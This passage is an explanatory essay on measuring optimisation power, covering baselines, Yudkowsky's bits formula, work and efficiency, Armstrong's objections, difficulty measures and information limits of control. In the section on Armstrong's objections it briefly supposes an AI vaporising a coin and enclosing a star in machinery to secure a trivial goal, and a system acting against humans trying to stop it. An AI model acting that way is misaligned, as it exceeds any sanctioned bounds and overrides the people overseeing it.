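### Baselines for a crater and a rocket

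MEG and the measure from Everitt and colleagues both use random choice as their baseline. Physical systems allow more options, and Altair's imaginary planet shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Fog hides the planet's surface, so the people who send the probes do not know that it has craters. In this example, the ordering for a probe has two ranks, "on the plot of ground at the bottom of the crater" and "anywhere else". The ordering for the rocket also has two, "sample on Earth" and "anywhere else".

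Under total ignorance, every location is equally likely. If the probe could be on any of 1,024 equal plots, reaching the bottom counts as ten bits. If the sample could be anywhere in a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres, Earth fills about one part in 13 trillion of that sphere, and reaching it counts as about 44 bits.

Now suppose we know some physics. We know where the probe landed, but not that the spot is on the crater's rim, and we know that objects on the ground usually stay put. We might then give the probe one chance in a million of reaching the bottom. For the rocket, Altair suggests treating as equally likely all orbits that pass through the launch site with the energy the fuel provides. Perhaps one in a billion of them ends on Earth. If we also know the crater's shape and the rocket's guidance program, both outcomes become nearly certain.

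Another baseline is a default action, such as leaving things alone. A probe left alone still rolls to the bottom. A sample that nobody launches stays where it is, unless a meteorite knocks it into space and it happens to reach Earth. We might give that one chance in 10¹⁸. The final baseline removes the optimiser and keeps everything else. The figures below follow from these probabilities, most of which are invented for illustration.

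| Baseline | Probe at the bottom | Sample on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | 10 bits | 44 bits |
| Physics without the crater or guidance | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Physics with the crater and guidance | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Leaving things alone | 0 bits | 60 bits |
| Optimiser removed | 20 bits with the crater filled in | 30 bits without the guidance, 60 without the rocket |

Altair concludes that there is not always an objective way to measure optimisation, and that the more we assume we know about a system, the less surprising its outcome will be. The second claim holds for knowledge of the mechanism, but knowing the starting point can make the outcome more surprising. Learning where the probe landed raised its figure from 10 bits to 20, and only learning about the crater brought it down to zero.

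Leaving things alone is the only baseline here that gives the rocket many bits and the crater none, which probably matches most people's intuition. It works because somebody could choose whether to launch the rocket, but natural selection involves no such choice and so has no equivalent default.

A sensible baseline can also correct for a bad ordering. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines ranking "the laws of physics hold" above a vast list of ways they might break. If every item counts equally, any system looks like a very strong optimiser. If the baseline gives the violations almost no probability, the score falls to about zero, as it would if we restricted the space to states that can occur. Another commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem.

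People often use ordinary human ability as their baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky remarks that a solution any person would see at once seems to deserve no credit, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could hardly find it. In 2008 he thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress. The programs of the time were achieving a good deal compared with a random noise generator.

### Finding the optimiser in order to remove it

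The last row of the table gives the rocket two figures because we can remove either its guidance or the whole vehicle. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, raises a more general form of this problem in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). In the airport example, the natural baseline is that the friend turns at random at each junction, which the visitor doesn't believe. If we sample possible drives from the visitor's actual beliefs, the turns vary but the car always reaches the airport. To get the baseline, we have to set aside what we know of the friend's competence while keeping the rest of our beliefs fixed. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would first need an "agency detector" to separate the agent from its surroundings. We could then use the measure to check optimisers we had already found, but not to find them.

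The problem is less serious for a process that generates many candidates and picks one. If a program tests a thousand designs and returns the best, we can compare its choice with the other 999. *Selection vs Control* (2019) contrasts this with a controller, which follows only one path. A rocket flies once, so we can call its target small only by comparison with flights that never happened.

Altair replied to Demski that we don't need to remove anything from the system. We can measure how far every possible trajectory moves up the ordering, then compare the trajectory we observed with the average. The average includes the optimiser's own trajectory, but the others outweigh it. Demski agreed that studying the dynamics of a whole system, as Flint does, avoids the need to remove the agent, but he did not find this comparison in Flint's work.

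Altair acknowledges that his method still requires a weight for each trajectory, and these weights are themselves a baseline. The weight of the optimiser's own trajectory also limits how much optimisation the method can measure. If that weight is 1/1,000, the baseline probability of doing at least as well is at least 1/1,000, so the measured optimisation is at most about ten bits.

Demski's own proposal uses an observer's actual beliefs, so it doesn't require imagining the optimiser absent. Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if she would copy his choice after learning it, were she pursuing that goal herself. However, Alice would not copy the moves of a chess player weaker than herself, and Altair objects that children are clearly agents even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski answers that we can judge a child from the viewpoint of an observer with less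 time or information. That may work, but the result then depends on the choice of observer, as it previously depended on the choice of baseline.

### Optimisers that we fully understand

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker argued that if optimisation depends on surprise, then nothing is an optimiser to someone who knows everything. He found it odd that an optimisation algorithm should stop being one just because you wrote it yourself and know where it will end up.

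Altair gave two replies. The first was that the measure uses how surprised we would be by the outcome if we believed that no optimisation process was present, not our actual beliefs. We can work that out however well we understand the real process. The second was that Yudkowsky's formula measures the amount of optimisation but does not define it. Altair defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. He compares the formula to length, which measures how much of an object there is but is not what makes it an object.

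A contributor to the same discussion illustrated the first reply with a robot that tidies a room. Its builder is almost certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, and gives tidiness a probability of 1/2048. When the robot tidies the room, it achieves eleven bits of optimisation, even though the builder knew it would succeed. If the builder had put the probability at 1/4096, the figure would have been twelve, so the robot counts as a stronger optimiser when the builder is more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy. Anyone who wants to avoid counterfactuals can run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in it only once.

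In that form the reply seems right for robots, which we can switch off, but it is harder to apply to natural selection on Earth, because we cannot rerun Earth's history without it. Altair also hopes to find a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. He suggests that a system is objectively being optimised when the shortest description of its state gets shorter, but says he is still working through the mathematics.

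Even with a good baseline, a surprising outcome may not be evidence of an optimiser. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* supposes that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of ten bits is then evidence against an optimiser, although an outcome at least that good has only a 1/1024 chance of occurring without one. To infer that an optimiser was at work, we also need to know how well an optimiser would probably have done.

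### Using derivatives instead of a baseline

*Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* (2023) tries to avoid using a probability distribution over outcomes. It describes the world as a causal network, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Some nodes lie in the past, some in the future, and some make up an actor in between. The method calculates how much a small change in a past node alters a future one, first with the actor free to respond and then with its output frozen.

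Suppose a one-degree fall in the outdoor temperature lowers a room's temperature by 0.8 degrees if we hold the heater's output fixed, but by only 0.1 degrees if the thermostat can respond. The thermostat has cut the weather's influence by a factor of eight. Turning the thermostat's dial, by contrast, changes the room's temperature only if the thermostat can respond. The essay calls nodes like the dial "utility-like", because their influence on the future flows through the actor, and calls a node "victim-like" if the actor removes its influence.

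The essay conjectures that a powerful optimiser controls a large set of future nodes, and that an AI is aligned only if its creators are among the utility-like nodes. It proves neither conjecture. It also has no settled way to pick out the actor, so Demski's problem of locating the agent remains. It suggests starting with a large set of nodes and removing them one at a time to see whether the region under control shrinks, but acknowledges that this may not always work.

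A commenter objected that we can know what an actor responds to without knowing what it wants. Both teams in a football match respond to the ball, but they want to send it to opposite ends. The reply was that the ball is victim-like, because the players force it towards a goal wherever it starts, while the position of the opponents' goal is utility-like for each team. This answers the football example, but the objection still applies to a thermostat wired backwards, so that turning the dial up cools the room. If we compare only the sizes of the influences, the dial is utility-like in both this thermostat and a normal one.

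The method also relies on counterfactuals. Freezing the heater means asking what would have happened if its output had stayed the same while the weather changed, and that unchanged output is a default action. But the method does not require saying how likely each outcome would have been.

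## Calculating how much optimisation took place

Once we have an ordering and a baseline, we can calculate the bits of optimisation by the method Yudkowsky gives in *Measuring Optimization Power*. We find every state that ranks at least as high as the one the system reached, add up the baseline probabilities of those states, and take minus the base-two logarithm of the total:

bits of optimisation = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good).

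Altair illustrates this with three flips of a fair coin, ranked by the number of heads. Each of the eight possible sequences has a probability of 1/8. Only one has three heads, so reaching it counts as 3 bits. For an outcome with two heads, we count the three sequences with two heads and the one with three.

| Heads | Sequences at least as good | Total probability | Bits of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
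| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Going from one head to two adds about 0.8 bits, and going from two to three adds 2 bits, because the number of bits depends on how rare an outcome at least that good is, rather than on the number of heads.

Chance alone produces some bits of optimisation. Three uncontrolled flips average 0.82 bits, and a state drawn at random from the sixteen-state toy system averages 1.23. Altair is not sure he likes this, because he feels an average state should have zero bits and the worst state a negative number. But the probability of getting ten or more bits by chance is at most 1/1024 under any baseline.

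### Work as a difference

A tidy room has the same number of bits whether a robot tidied it or found it that way. To measure what the robot did, we subtract the bits of the starting state from those of the final state. The difference is the work:

work = log₂ (p_start / p_end),

where p_start is the baseline probability of a state at least as good as the starting one, and p_end is the same for the final one.

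In the toy system of 16 states, twelve are at least as good as state 12, and three are at least as good as state 3. State 12 therefore has log₂(16/12) ≈ 0.42 bits and state 3 has log₂(16/3) ≈ 2.42 bits. A run from state 12 to state 3 is log₂(12/3) = 2 bits of optimisation.

Altair calls the number of bits for a single state its absolute optimisation, and the difference in bits between two states relative optimisation. DragonGod's *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* derives the same formula from entropy. It defines work as the entropy of the starting macrostate minus the entropy of the final one, where a configuration's macrostate contains every configuration at least as good as it. If all states are equally likely, the run from 12 to 3 does log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits of work, as before.

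When states are not equally likely, the two formulas agree only if we calculate a macrostate's entropy from the logarithm of its total probability. Suppose the worst of four states has a baseline probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. Moving from the worst state to the third best does log₂(1/0.03) = 5.1 bits of work. If we instead applied Shannon's entropy formula to the states inside each macrostate, we would get 0.24 bits at the start and 1.58 at the end, so the improvement would count as −1.3 bits. DragonGod wants better configurations to have less probable macrostates and to represent more work, which rules out the Shannon version. Altair also requires an ordering that ranks every pair of states, while DragonGod allows several objectives, which can leave some pairs unranked.

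Work adds up along a path. Going from state 12 to state 6 takes one bit of work and going on to state 3 takes another, while going back from 3 to 12 counts as −2 bits. Any round trip therefore does zero work. *Optimization* mentions a case from evolution in which gene variant A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each replacement looks like an improvement, but three of them return the population to where it began. No ordering fits such a cycle, so the formula doesn't apply, and Yudkowsky does not count going round it as optimisation.

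### Why work differs from the shrinking of the region

The toy process takes eight possible starting states, 9 to 16, to one, which is a reduction of log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. This differs from the 2 bits of work and the 2.42 bits of the final state because it compares the number of states before and after, regardless of their rank. The work done from state 12 also depends on states that the process never involves. The calculation counts states 1 to 8 as at least as good as the starting state, although they lie outside the basin, and states 1 and 2 as at least as good as the final state, although the process never reaches them.

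Three processes on the same basin show how much the two quantities can differ. The averages treat the eight starting states as equally likely.

| What happens to states 9 to 16 | Reduction in possible states | Average work |
|---|---|---|
| All go to state 3 | 3 bits | 2.03 bits |
| All go to state 16 | 3 bits | −0.38 bits |
| Each rises by eight ranks | 0 bits | 1.71 bits |

The reduction determines how much entropy a process must move elsewhere, and the work measures how far the process moves the system up the ordering.

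### Power, efficiency and repeated runs

DragonGod chose the word "work" by analogy with physics, where it means the force on an object multiplied by the distance it moves in the direction of the force. Power is work per unit of time, so its unit here is bits per second. Efficiency is work per unit of some other resource, such as bits per joule of energy or bits per computation. Suppose two programs each do two bits of work. The first takes one second and uses ten joules, and the second takes four seconds and uses one joule. The first has four times the power (2 bits per second against 0.5), and the second has ten times the efficiency (2 bits per joule against 0.2).

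Dividing bits by resources can be misleading because bits are logarithms. Someone guessing at random needs about 1,000 guesses on average to reach ten bits and about a million to reach twenty. A program that reaches ten bits in 1,000 computations and one that reaches twenty in 2,000 both achieve one bit per hundred computations. But if each guess takes one computation, the first program is no better than guessing, while the second is about 500 times faster than guessing. Yudkowsky, who had proposed dividing by resources, soon conceded that minds with the same ratio may not be equally well designed.

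Bits also add up across independent systems. Armstrong, whose objections come below, describes a process that hits a target with a probability of 1/4 in one system and 1/8 in another. The joint probability is 1/32, so the total is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. This works only if "at least as good" means matching or beating the actual outcome in both systems. Suppose two copies of the toy system both end in state 3. Their separate scores add up to 4.8 bits. If we instead rank pairs by the sum of their two ranks, a pair such as states 1 and 5 counts as equally good. Fifteen of the 256 pairs then qualify instead of nine, and the total falls to 4.1 bits.

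When bits are added across runs, a machine's total grows each time it repeats the same job, even if it gets no better at it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a device that solves a puzzle with eight states, always leaving it in the single best one. It achieves 3 bits in one run and 6 bits over two. The commenter suggests using the total to measure the optimisation exerted, and the expected number of bits per run to measure the strength of the device.

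The expected figure also allows for luck. In the commenter's example, another device leaves the puzzle sometimes in the best state and sometimes in the second best. Three runs yield 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33. But if the device reaches the best state 99.99% of the time, its expected figure is almost 3 bits, and the three runs were unlucky. We therefore need either many runs or some knowledge of its mechanism to judge a device's strength.

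### Armstrong's objections

In June 2012 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford University, listed several problems with Yudkowsky's measure. The first was that it depends on circumstances. An idiot king gets more of what he wants than a brilliant peasant, so he has more bits of optimisation. Armstrong didn't consider this a fault, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. But it means the bits are a poor guide to intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point with a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can achieve more than Einstein.

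The number of bits also depends on the system's goal. Armstrong compares a system whose goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical one whose goal is to compose it while in the Andromeda galaxy. The second will probably fail and so have fewer bits, yet it is plausibly more dangerous. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The baseline probability of success is about 1/2, so the AI can never achieve more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to power an endless check that the coin is gone.

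A low figure is no evidence that a system is weak or harmless, though the formula is not at fault in these cases. Armstrong considered measuring what a system achieves while humans try to stop it. A powerful system with nearly impossible goals would still do badly on that test, so he suggested that the difference between its figures with and without human opposition might be more useful.

His next objection is that bits can misjudge gambles because they ignore how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, worth 0 to 7 points. The outcome worth 7 has 3 bits, the one worth 6 has 2, and the one worth 4 has 1. A system with an even chance of getting 7 points or 4 averages 2 bits, the same as a system certain to get 6. If the best outcome is instead worth ten trillion points, the ordering and the bits stay the same, but the gamble is now far better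 than a certain 6. If the second-best outcome then rises to ten trillion minus one, it still has 2 bits, but getting it for certain is far better than the gamble.

Treating the bits as an entropy doesn't help. The entropy of a mixture is the average entropy of its parts plus an amount for the uncertainty about which part occurs, here one bit, so the gamble would get 3 bits, as many as getting the best outcome for certain. The average correctly gives the number of bits the system achieves per run, but it doesn't measure how good the gamble is. Measuring that requires utilities, which several of the measures in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* use.

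Armstrong's last problem is that the baseline gives the probabilities of final states if the system had not existed, but a complete final state includes the system itself. A tidy room with a robot in it is a different state from a tidy room without one, and the baseline allows only the second. Armstrong concludes that we need a coarser description that treats the two as the same. For a tidying robot, we can describe the room and leave out the robot. This fails for a system whose goal is its own survival. Such a system can't survive in a world where it never existed, so the baseline probability of its goal is zero and the formula gives infinitely many bits.

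DragonGod says that calling the quantity "work" instead of "power" seems to remove Armstrong's objections. The change does answer the objection about the king and the peasant, since nobody expects the work done on one occasion to measure general ability, but it leaves open how to value a gamble and how to match worlds with and without the system.

DragonGod's construction also lets the baseline include other optimisers, so that we can measure what one of them adds. Suppose a design is so good that a random one would match it once in a million tries, while human researchers working alone would match it one time in eight. If an AI helps them reach it, the AI adds 3 of the 20 bits of optimisation. These contributions need not sum to the total. If the AI alone would also have matched the design one time in eight, the humans add 3 bits as well, which leaves 14 bits that are not attributed to either.

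### Enlarging the search space

Armstrong credits another example to Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of the measure. A machine has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If it can print numbers of up to ten digits, printing 0 counts as 33 bits of optimisation. If the limit is twenty digits, it counts as 66 bits, although the task is no harder.

Work does not have this problem when there is a definite starting state. Suppose the machine changes its display from 999 to 0. A thousand numbers are at least as good as 999, and one is at least as good as 0, so the work is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, for either length of display. Adding states worse than the starting one lowers both probabilities in the formula by the same factor, which cancels, but adding states that rank between the start and the finish still increases the work.

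Many searches have no natural starting state. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Tyler points out that when someone is trying to compress the human genome, it makes no difference whether they consider programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. If all programs are equally likely, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the measured optimisation. If the baseline instead halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length, the larger limit hardly changes it, because the longer programs together have so little probability. Tyler's objection is therefore strong against counting states equally but much weaker against the measure itself, which allows any baseline.

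### Improbable is not the same as difficult

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two tasks. The first is to find the number y for which x + y = z, given x and z, which takes only subtraction. The second, called Boolean satisfiability, is to find true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every case of the second task quickly.

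We can set up both tasks so that a random guess has the same odds of success. If y is a 300-digit binary number, one value in 2³⁰⁰ is correct, and the odds are the same for a formula with 300 variables that only one assignment makes true. Both answers count as 300 bits, though the method a pocket calculator uses finds the first at once and the second may be infeasible to find. The commenter concludes that we can learn little about how sophisticated an algorithm is from the odds of succeeding by chance.

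Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in 2008. A reader compared producing ten million identical binary digits with producing ten million that form a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first condition, so meeting it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Far more strings form a pleasant song, so the second task counts as fewer bits, yet it is much harder for us. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately see a short program that does it, and don't notice the work of inventing that program. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester would find the first task harder.

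He said he was measuring outcomes, not the effort they take, because effort depends on who is searching. A problem that one mind solves easily may defeat another. He gave the example of draughts, for which programmers had recently written a program that plays provably correctly from the usual starting position. If an easy solution meant no optimisation, playing draughts would now require none.

 

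Measures of this kind are useful for assessing how far a system has moved the world, which is what matters for its effects. They are less useful to engineers comparing algorithms, who want to know how much effort each one used.

The same distinction settles much of an argument about exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn. Tyler complained that a measure without resource limits gives this crude method the highest score. A participant in the 2012 discussion replied that the bits measure the outcomes a particular system achieves with the hardware and time it has. If somebody will destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its search needs a century, the AI achieves nothing. Tyler largely accepted this but insisted that the limits be stated, since ten minutes of exhaustive search gives different results from ten years of it.

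### Measuring difficulty by program length and running time

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, propose a measure of the effort a problem requires. They define the difficulty of a problem as the smallest value of

length of the program in bits + log₂ (number of steps it runs for)

among all programs that solve it. A solution must include a certificate, which is a proof that the answer is correct.

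Their example is to find the x between −1 and 1 that makes 3x² + x as large as possible, to within 0.001. The answer is 1. Without the certificate, which proves that the answer is correct, a program that just prints "1" would qualify, and every problem with a short answer would count as easy. The proof here is that a maximum must lie either at an end of the interval or where the slope, 6x + 1, is zero. That leaves −1, −1/6 and 1, where the function equals 2, −1/12 and 4.

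Adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time treats knowledge in the program and time spent searching as interchangeable. If a program searches about a million candidates, ten extra bits of code could narrow the search to 1/1024 of them. This adds ten to the length and reduces the base-2 logarithm of the running time by ten, so the sum stays the same.

Exhaustive search of N candidates takes a number of steps roughly proportional to N, so the difficulty is at most about log₂ N plus a constant, ignoring the work of listing the candidates. Yudkowsky's measure also gives log₂ N bits for finding the single best of N equally likely candidates. In the example, about 2,000 points give 11 bits. A precision of one billionth raises this to two billion points and 31 bits, but the proof by slopes is hardly any longer, so difficulty can stay low while improbability grows.

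The two tasks with equal odds now differ in difficulty. Subtracting 300-digit binary numbers takes a short program and a few hundred steps, so its difficulty is a constant plus about 8 or 9 bits. The best known general methods for satisfiability take time exponential in the number of variables, so as far as anyone knows, the difficulty of the hardest formulas grows in proportion to that number.

Alpcan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out computing resources such as parallel processors, and that nobody has yet developed practical ways to estimate the quantity it defines. The definition also applies to problems rather than systems, and it requires a proof that the answer is the best available or very close to it, which nobody has for a car or a wing. Yudkowsky's measure requires no such proof, and it gives a partial score to an outcome that is good but not the best.

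## Correcting for what is physically possible

Most spaces that are easy to describe contain states that could never occur, and Yudkowsky's formula counts them too. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how the calculation changes if the domain makes some desirable situations impossible. To answer, we have to define "impossible" and then score an outcome against only the states that can occur.

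### Four nested sets

Suppose we ask where a car could be in half an hour and how fast it could be moving. There are four sets of answers, each inside the one before:

- Every configuration we can describe. This includes the car travelling at twice the speed of light.
- Every configuration that physical law allows. Nothing can travel faster than light, but the car could be parked on the Moon.
- Every configuration reachable from the present state. The car is in the city and has an ordinary engine, so in half an hour it can be at most about 100 kilometres away.
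- Every configuration that a given agent can reach with its resources. If the driver has half a litre of petrol and no money, the limit is about five kilometres.

The set that takes all these limits into account is the realisable set. It depends on the deadline as well as the means, since a driver with a week to spare could earn the money for more petrol.

The literature on optimisation makes some of these distinctions. In mathematics, the feasible set of an optimisation problem is the set of permitted inputs. In control engineering, the reachable set of a system is the set of states that some sequence of inputs can bring it to. *The Reachability of Computer Programs* (Silva Filho, da Rocha and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes programs in a purely symbolic space from those a programmer can discover in the physical world, and notes that the shortest program for a task is not necessarily the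 most accessible. Yudkowsky's formula, by contrast, divides by the size of the whole space.

The realisable set must include the outcomes of every choice open to the agent. If the world is deterministic and the starting state includes the driver's brain, only one final state is possible, so the outcome always scores zero bits. We therefore hold the petrol, the roads and the engine fixed, and include every route the driver could take with them.

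Correcting for what is physically possible requires distinguishing an agent's physical abilities from its judgement. A person with a spinal injury may be unable to raise an arm, but we would not call them less intelligent for that, because raising the arm is not one of their options. If the paralysis comes from brain damage, the injury is in the organ that makes choices, so it is less clear whether the person lacks the option or fails to take it.

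### Deriving the correction

Let P be the baseline distribution, G the set of states at least as good as the outcome, and R the realisable set. Over the whole space, the outcome scores −log₂ P(G) bits. To compare it only with states that can occur, we drop the states outside R and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The probability of a state at least as good becomes P(G and R)/P(R), and the score is minus the base-two logarithm of that. Subtracting the restricted score from the original one gives

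bits over everything − bits over R = log₂ [P(G and R) / (P(G) P(R))].

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of the two events. It is positive when good states are more common among the realisable states than in the whole space, and the restriction then lowers the score. It is negative when good states are rarer among the realisable states, and the restriction then raises the score. If they are equally common in both, the score stays the same.

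In the sixteen-state toy system, suppose that only states 3, 6, 12 and 15 can occur. Reaching state 3 still scores 2.42 bits over all sixteen states, but it is the best of the four that can occur, so among those it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The formula gives the same difference, log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42. State 1, which would score the maximum of 4 bits, cannot occur, so anyone who compared 2.42 with 4 would wrongly conclude that the process had missed a better state that it could have reached.

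Now suppose that only states 1, 14, 15 and 16 can occur. Reaching state 15 scores just 0.09 bits over all sixteen states, because only one state is worse. Among the four that can occur, one in four is worse, and the score rises to 0.42. The same restriction lowers the score of state 1:

| Outcome | Bits over all sixteen states | Bits over the four that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4 | 2 |
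| State 14 | 0.19 | 1 |
| State 15 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| State 16 | 0 | 0 |

The restriction never lowers a score by more than log₂(1/P(R)), which is 2 bits here. It lowers the score by exactly that amount when every state at least as good as the outcome can occur, as with state 1.

A Rubik's cube is a real example. Someone who takes one apart can put its 20 movable pieces back in about 5.2 × 10²⁰ ways, but turning the faces of a solved cube reaches only one in twelve of these. If all arrangements are equally likely, the solved cube scores 68.8 bits over all of them and 65.2 bits over those that turning can reach, a difference of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If someone twists a single corner in its socket, the solved cube is no longer in the realisable set of a player who can only turn the faces, though it is still in the realisable set of a player who can pull the corner out.

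Counting only the states that can occur also changes the work. In the second toy case, moving from state 15 to state 14 is 0.10 bits of work over all sixteen states and 0.58 bits over the four that can occur. Moving from state 15 to state 1 is 3.91 bits over all sixteen and 1.58 over the four, because the second count leaves out the twelve impossible states in between.

The correction is zero if the baseline gives every state outside R a probability of zero. A baseline that describes what would happen without the process gives many of these states zero probability, because it excludes states that break physical law. The correction matters most when we give every state equal probability, as in the toy system.

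### Comparing agents with different options

Restricting the space lets us compare how well Armstrong's idiot king and brilliant peasant each chose among the options they had. Suppose the peasant has four equally likely options and takes the best, while the king has 1,024 equally likely options and takes one that a quarter of them match or beat. Each scores 2 bits over their own options. The peasant chose better, because the most the peasant could have scored was 2 bits, while the king could have scored 10.

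But the king may still have changed the country far more, and the restricted scores do not reflect this. To compare effects, we must measure both agents over the same space. The size of the realisable set therefore matters in its own right, including in arguments about AI risk.

### A taco in the city and in the desert

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert, and found it odd that Yudkowsky's measure depends only on which state an agent reaches, not on how hard it was to reach. If we count all describable states equally, getting a taco scores the same number of bits in both places.

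The commenter also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the agent's own ordering and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation, although both seem equally hard to press. Similarly, picking up a bottle of water from a table is trivial, but making one out of particles in thermodynamic equilibrium would be enormously hard.

Using the realisable set, R, solves the button problem. Only two outcomes can occur, so if they are equally likely, neither press can score more than one bit. It also handles the case of a desert with no food in range, because the taco is then outside R.

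A desert with a taco stand a day's walk away is a harder case, since a taco is now possible in both places but not equally likely. We could give getting a taco a baseline probability of 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, so that it counts as 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The commenter considers a baseline of this kind but asks how we know that a taco is less likely in the desert. The commenter therefore regards the default distribution as the entire problem, because finding it would mean working out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

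We can make some progress by assigning probabilities to actions instead of outcomes. If a person in Berkeley could take any of 1,024 short walks, and 64 of them pass a taco stand, getting a taco counts as 4 bits. We can count the walks on a street map, so we don't need a separate judgement about how likely tacos are. But we still have to decide what counts as one action and whether all walks are equally likely, and different decisions give different scores. The commenter seems right that restricting the space does not determine the weights. The objection is too strong if it means that we know nothing until we have the weights, because we can already use physics and the starting state to assign many states a probability of zero.

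### What a controller can do without looking

A state can be in the realisable set even if nobody can bring it about reliably. For example, a roulette ball can land on 17, but a player can't make it do so. The same reader who asked about impossible situations placed games on a spectrum by how much intelligence can influence the outcome, from fair roulette (not at all) through blackjack (slightly) to chess and Go.

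An agent's ignorance can have the same effect as chance. Suppose a switch is at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent can either flip it or leave it alone. The agent can get the switch to 1 from either position, by flipping it from 0 or leaving it at 1. But an agent that can't see the switch has no single action that works in both cases.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller in this position can achieve. They distinguish open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, from closed-loop control, in which it acts on what it observes. Their limit is

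ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy under closed-loop control, and ΔH_open is the largest fall that open-loop control can achieve. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's starting state X and the controller's state C, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit the controller learns about X can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the best open-loop result.

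Touchette and Lloyd use a switch of this kind as their example. Flipping the switch or leaving it alone only rearranges the two positions, so ΔH_open is zero. If the controller measures the position, it has one bit of information and can always set the switch to 1, which removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is right 90% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits, and the switch ends at 1 with a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is again exactly the limit.

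A controller that could force the switch to 1 from either position would not need to measure the switch first. In that case ΔH_open is one bit, and the controller releases at least Landauer's bound in waste heat instead of using information about the switch's position.

The proof groups the runs by the action the controller took. Within each group, the controller behaves exactly like an open-loop controller that always takes that action, so the entropy falls by at most ΔH_open. This holds for every action and therefore for the average over them. But knowing the action also reduces our uncertainty about the starting state, by I(X;C) bits on average. When we combine the groups, the starting entropy rises by that amount and the final entropy cannot go down, so the total fall is at most ΔH_open + I(X;C).

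The limit also applies to a controller that only has to keep a system where it is. Under the doubling rule from Altair's examples of ergodic systems, a narrow interval of possible values for a number doubles in width at every step, which adds one bit of uncertainty. If a controller can shift the number but not undo the stretching, it needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the number inside an interval of fixed width. Touchette and Lloyd obtain the same kind of result for the logistic map, a standard example of chaos that replaces x with rx(1 − x). Their controller makes small adjustments to r.

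*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an explanatory essay on LessWrong, compares open-loop control to earplugs and closed-loop control to noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce the noise whatever it is. The headphones pick up the incoming sound and play an inverted copy of it, so their internal state must contain information about the sound.

### A guessing game

The essay also describes a game in which a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random. A player then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to minimise the entropy of the output.

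A player who has seen the first few digits copies them and guesses 1 for the rest. The entropy of the output starts at 5 bits and falls as follows:

| Digits seen | Entropy of the output | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 3 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 4 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits | 5 bits |

The fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy, although it carries only one bit of information. The limit applies to the total rather than to each digit, so this doesn't break it. With five digits the player could remove up to ΔH_open + 5 bits, and actually removes 5 bits.

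In this game, ΔH_open is one bit, not 0.06, because the definition takes the best open-loop result over every possible starting distribution. The best case is when the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. A player who always enters 11111 then makes the output 00000 every time, which removes one bit of uncertainty without any observation.

An observer can use the limit in reverse to work out the minimum a player must have known. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper from 2004, states that a controller must gather at least ΔH_closed − ΔH_open bits. If the entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83, the player had at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information. The player actually had four bits, and a different starting distribution gives a closer estimate. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always matches,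 the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the observer can infer at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits.

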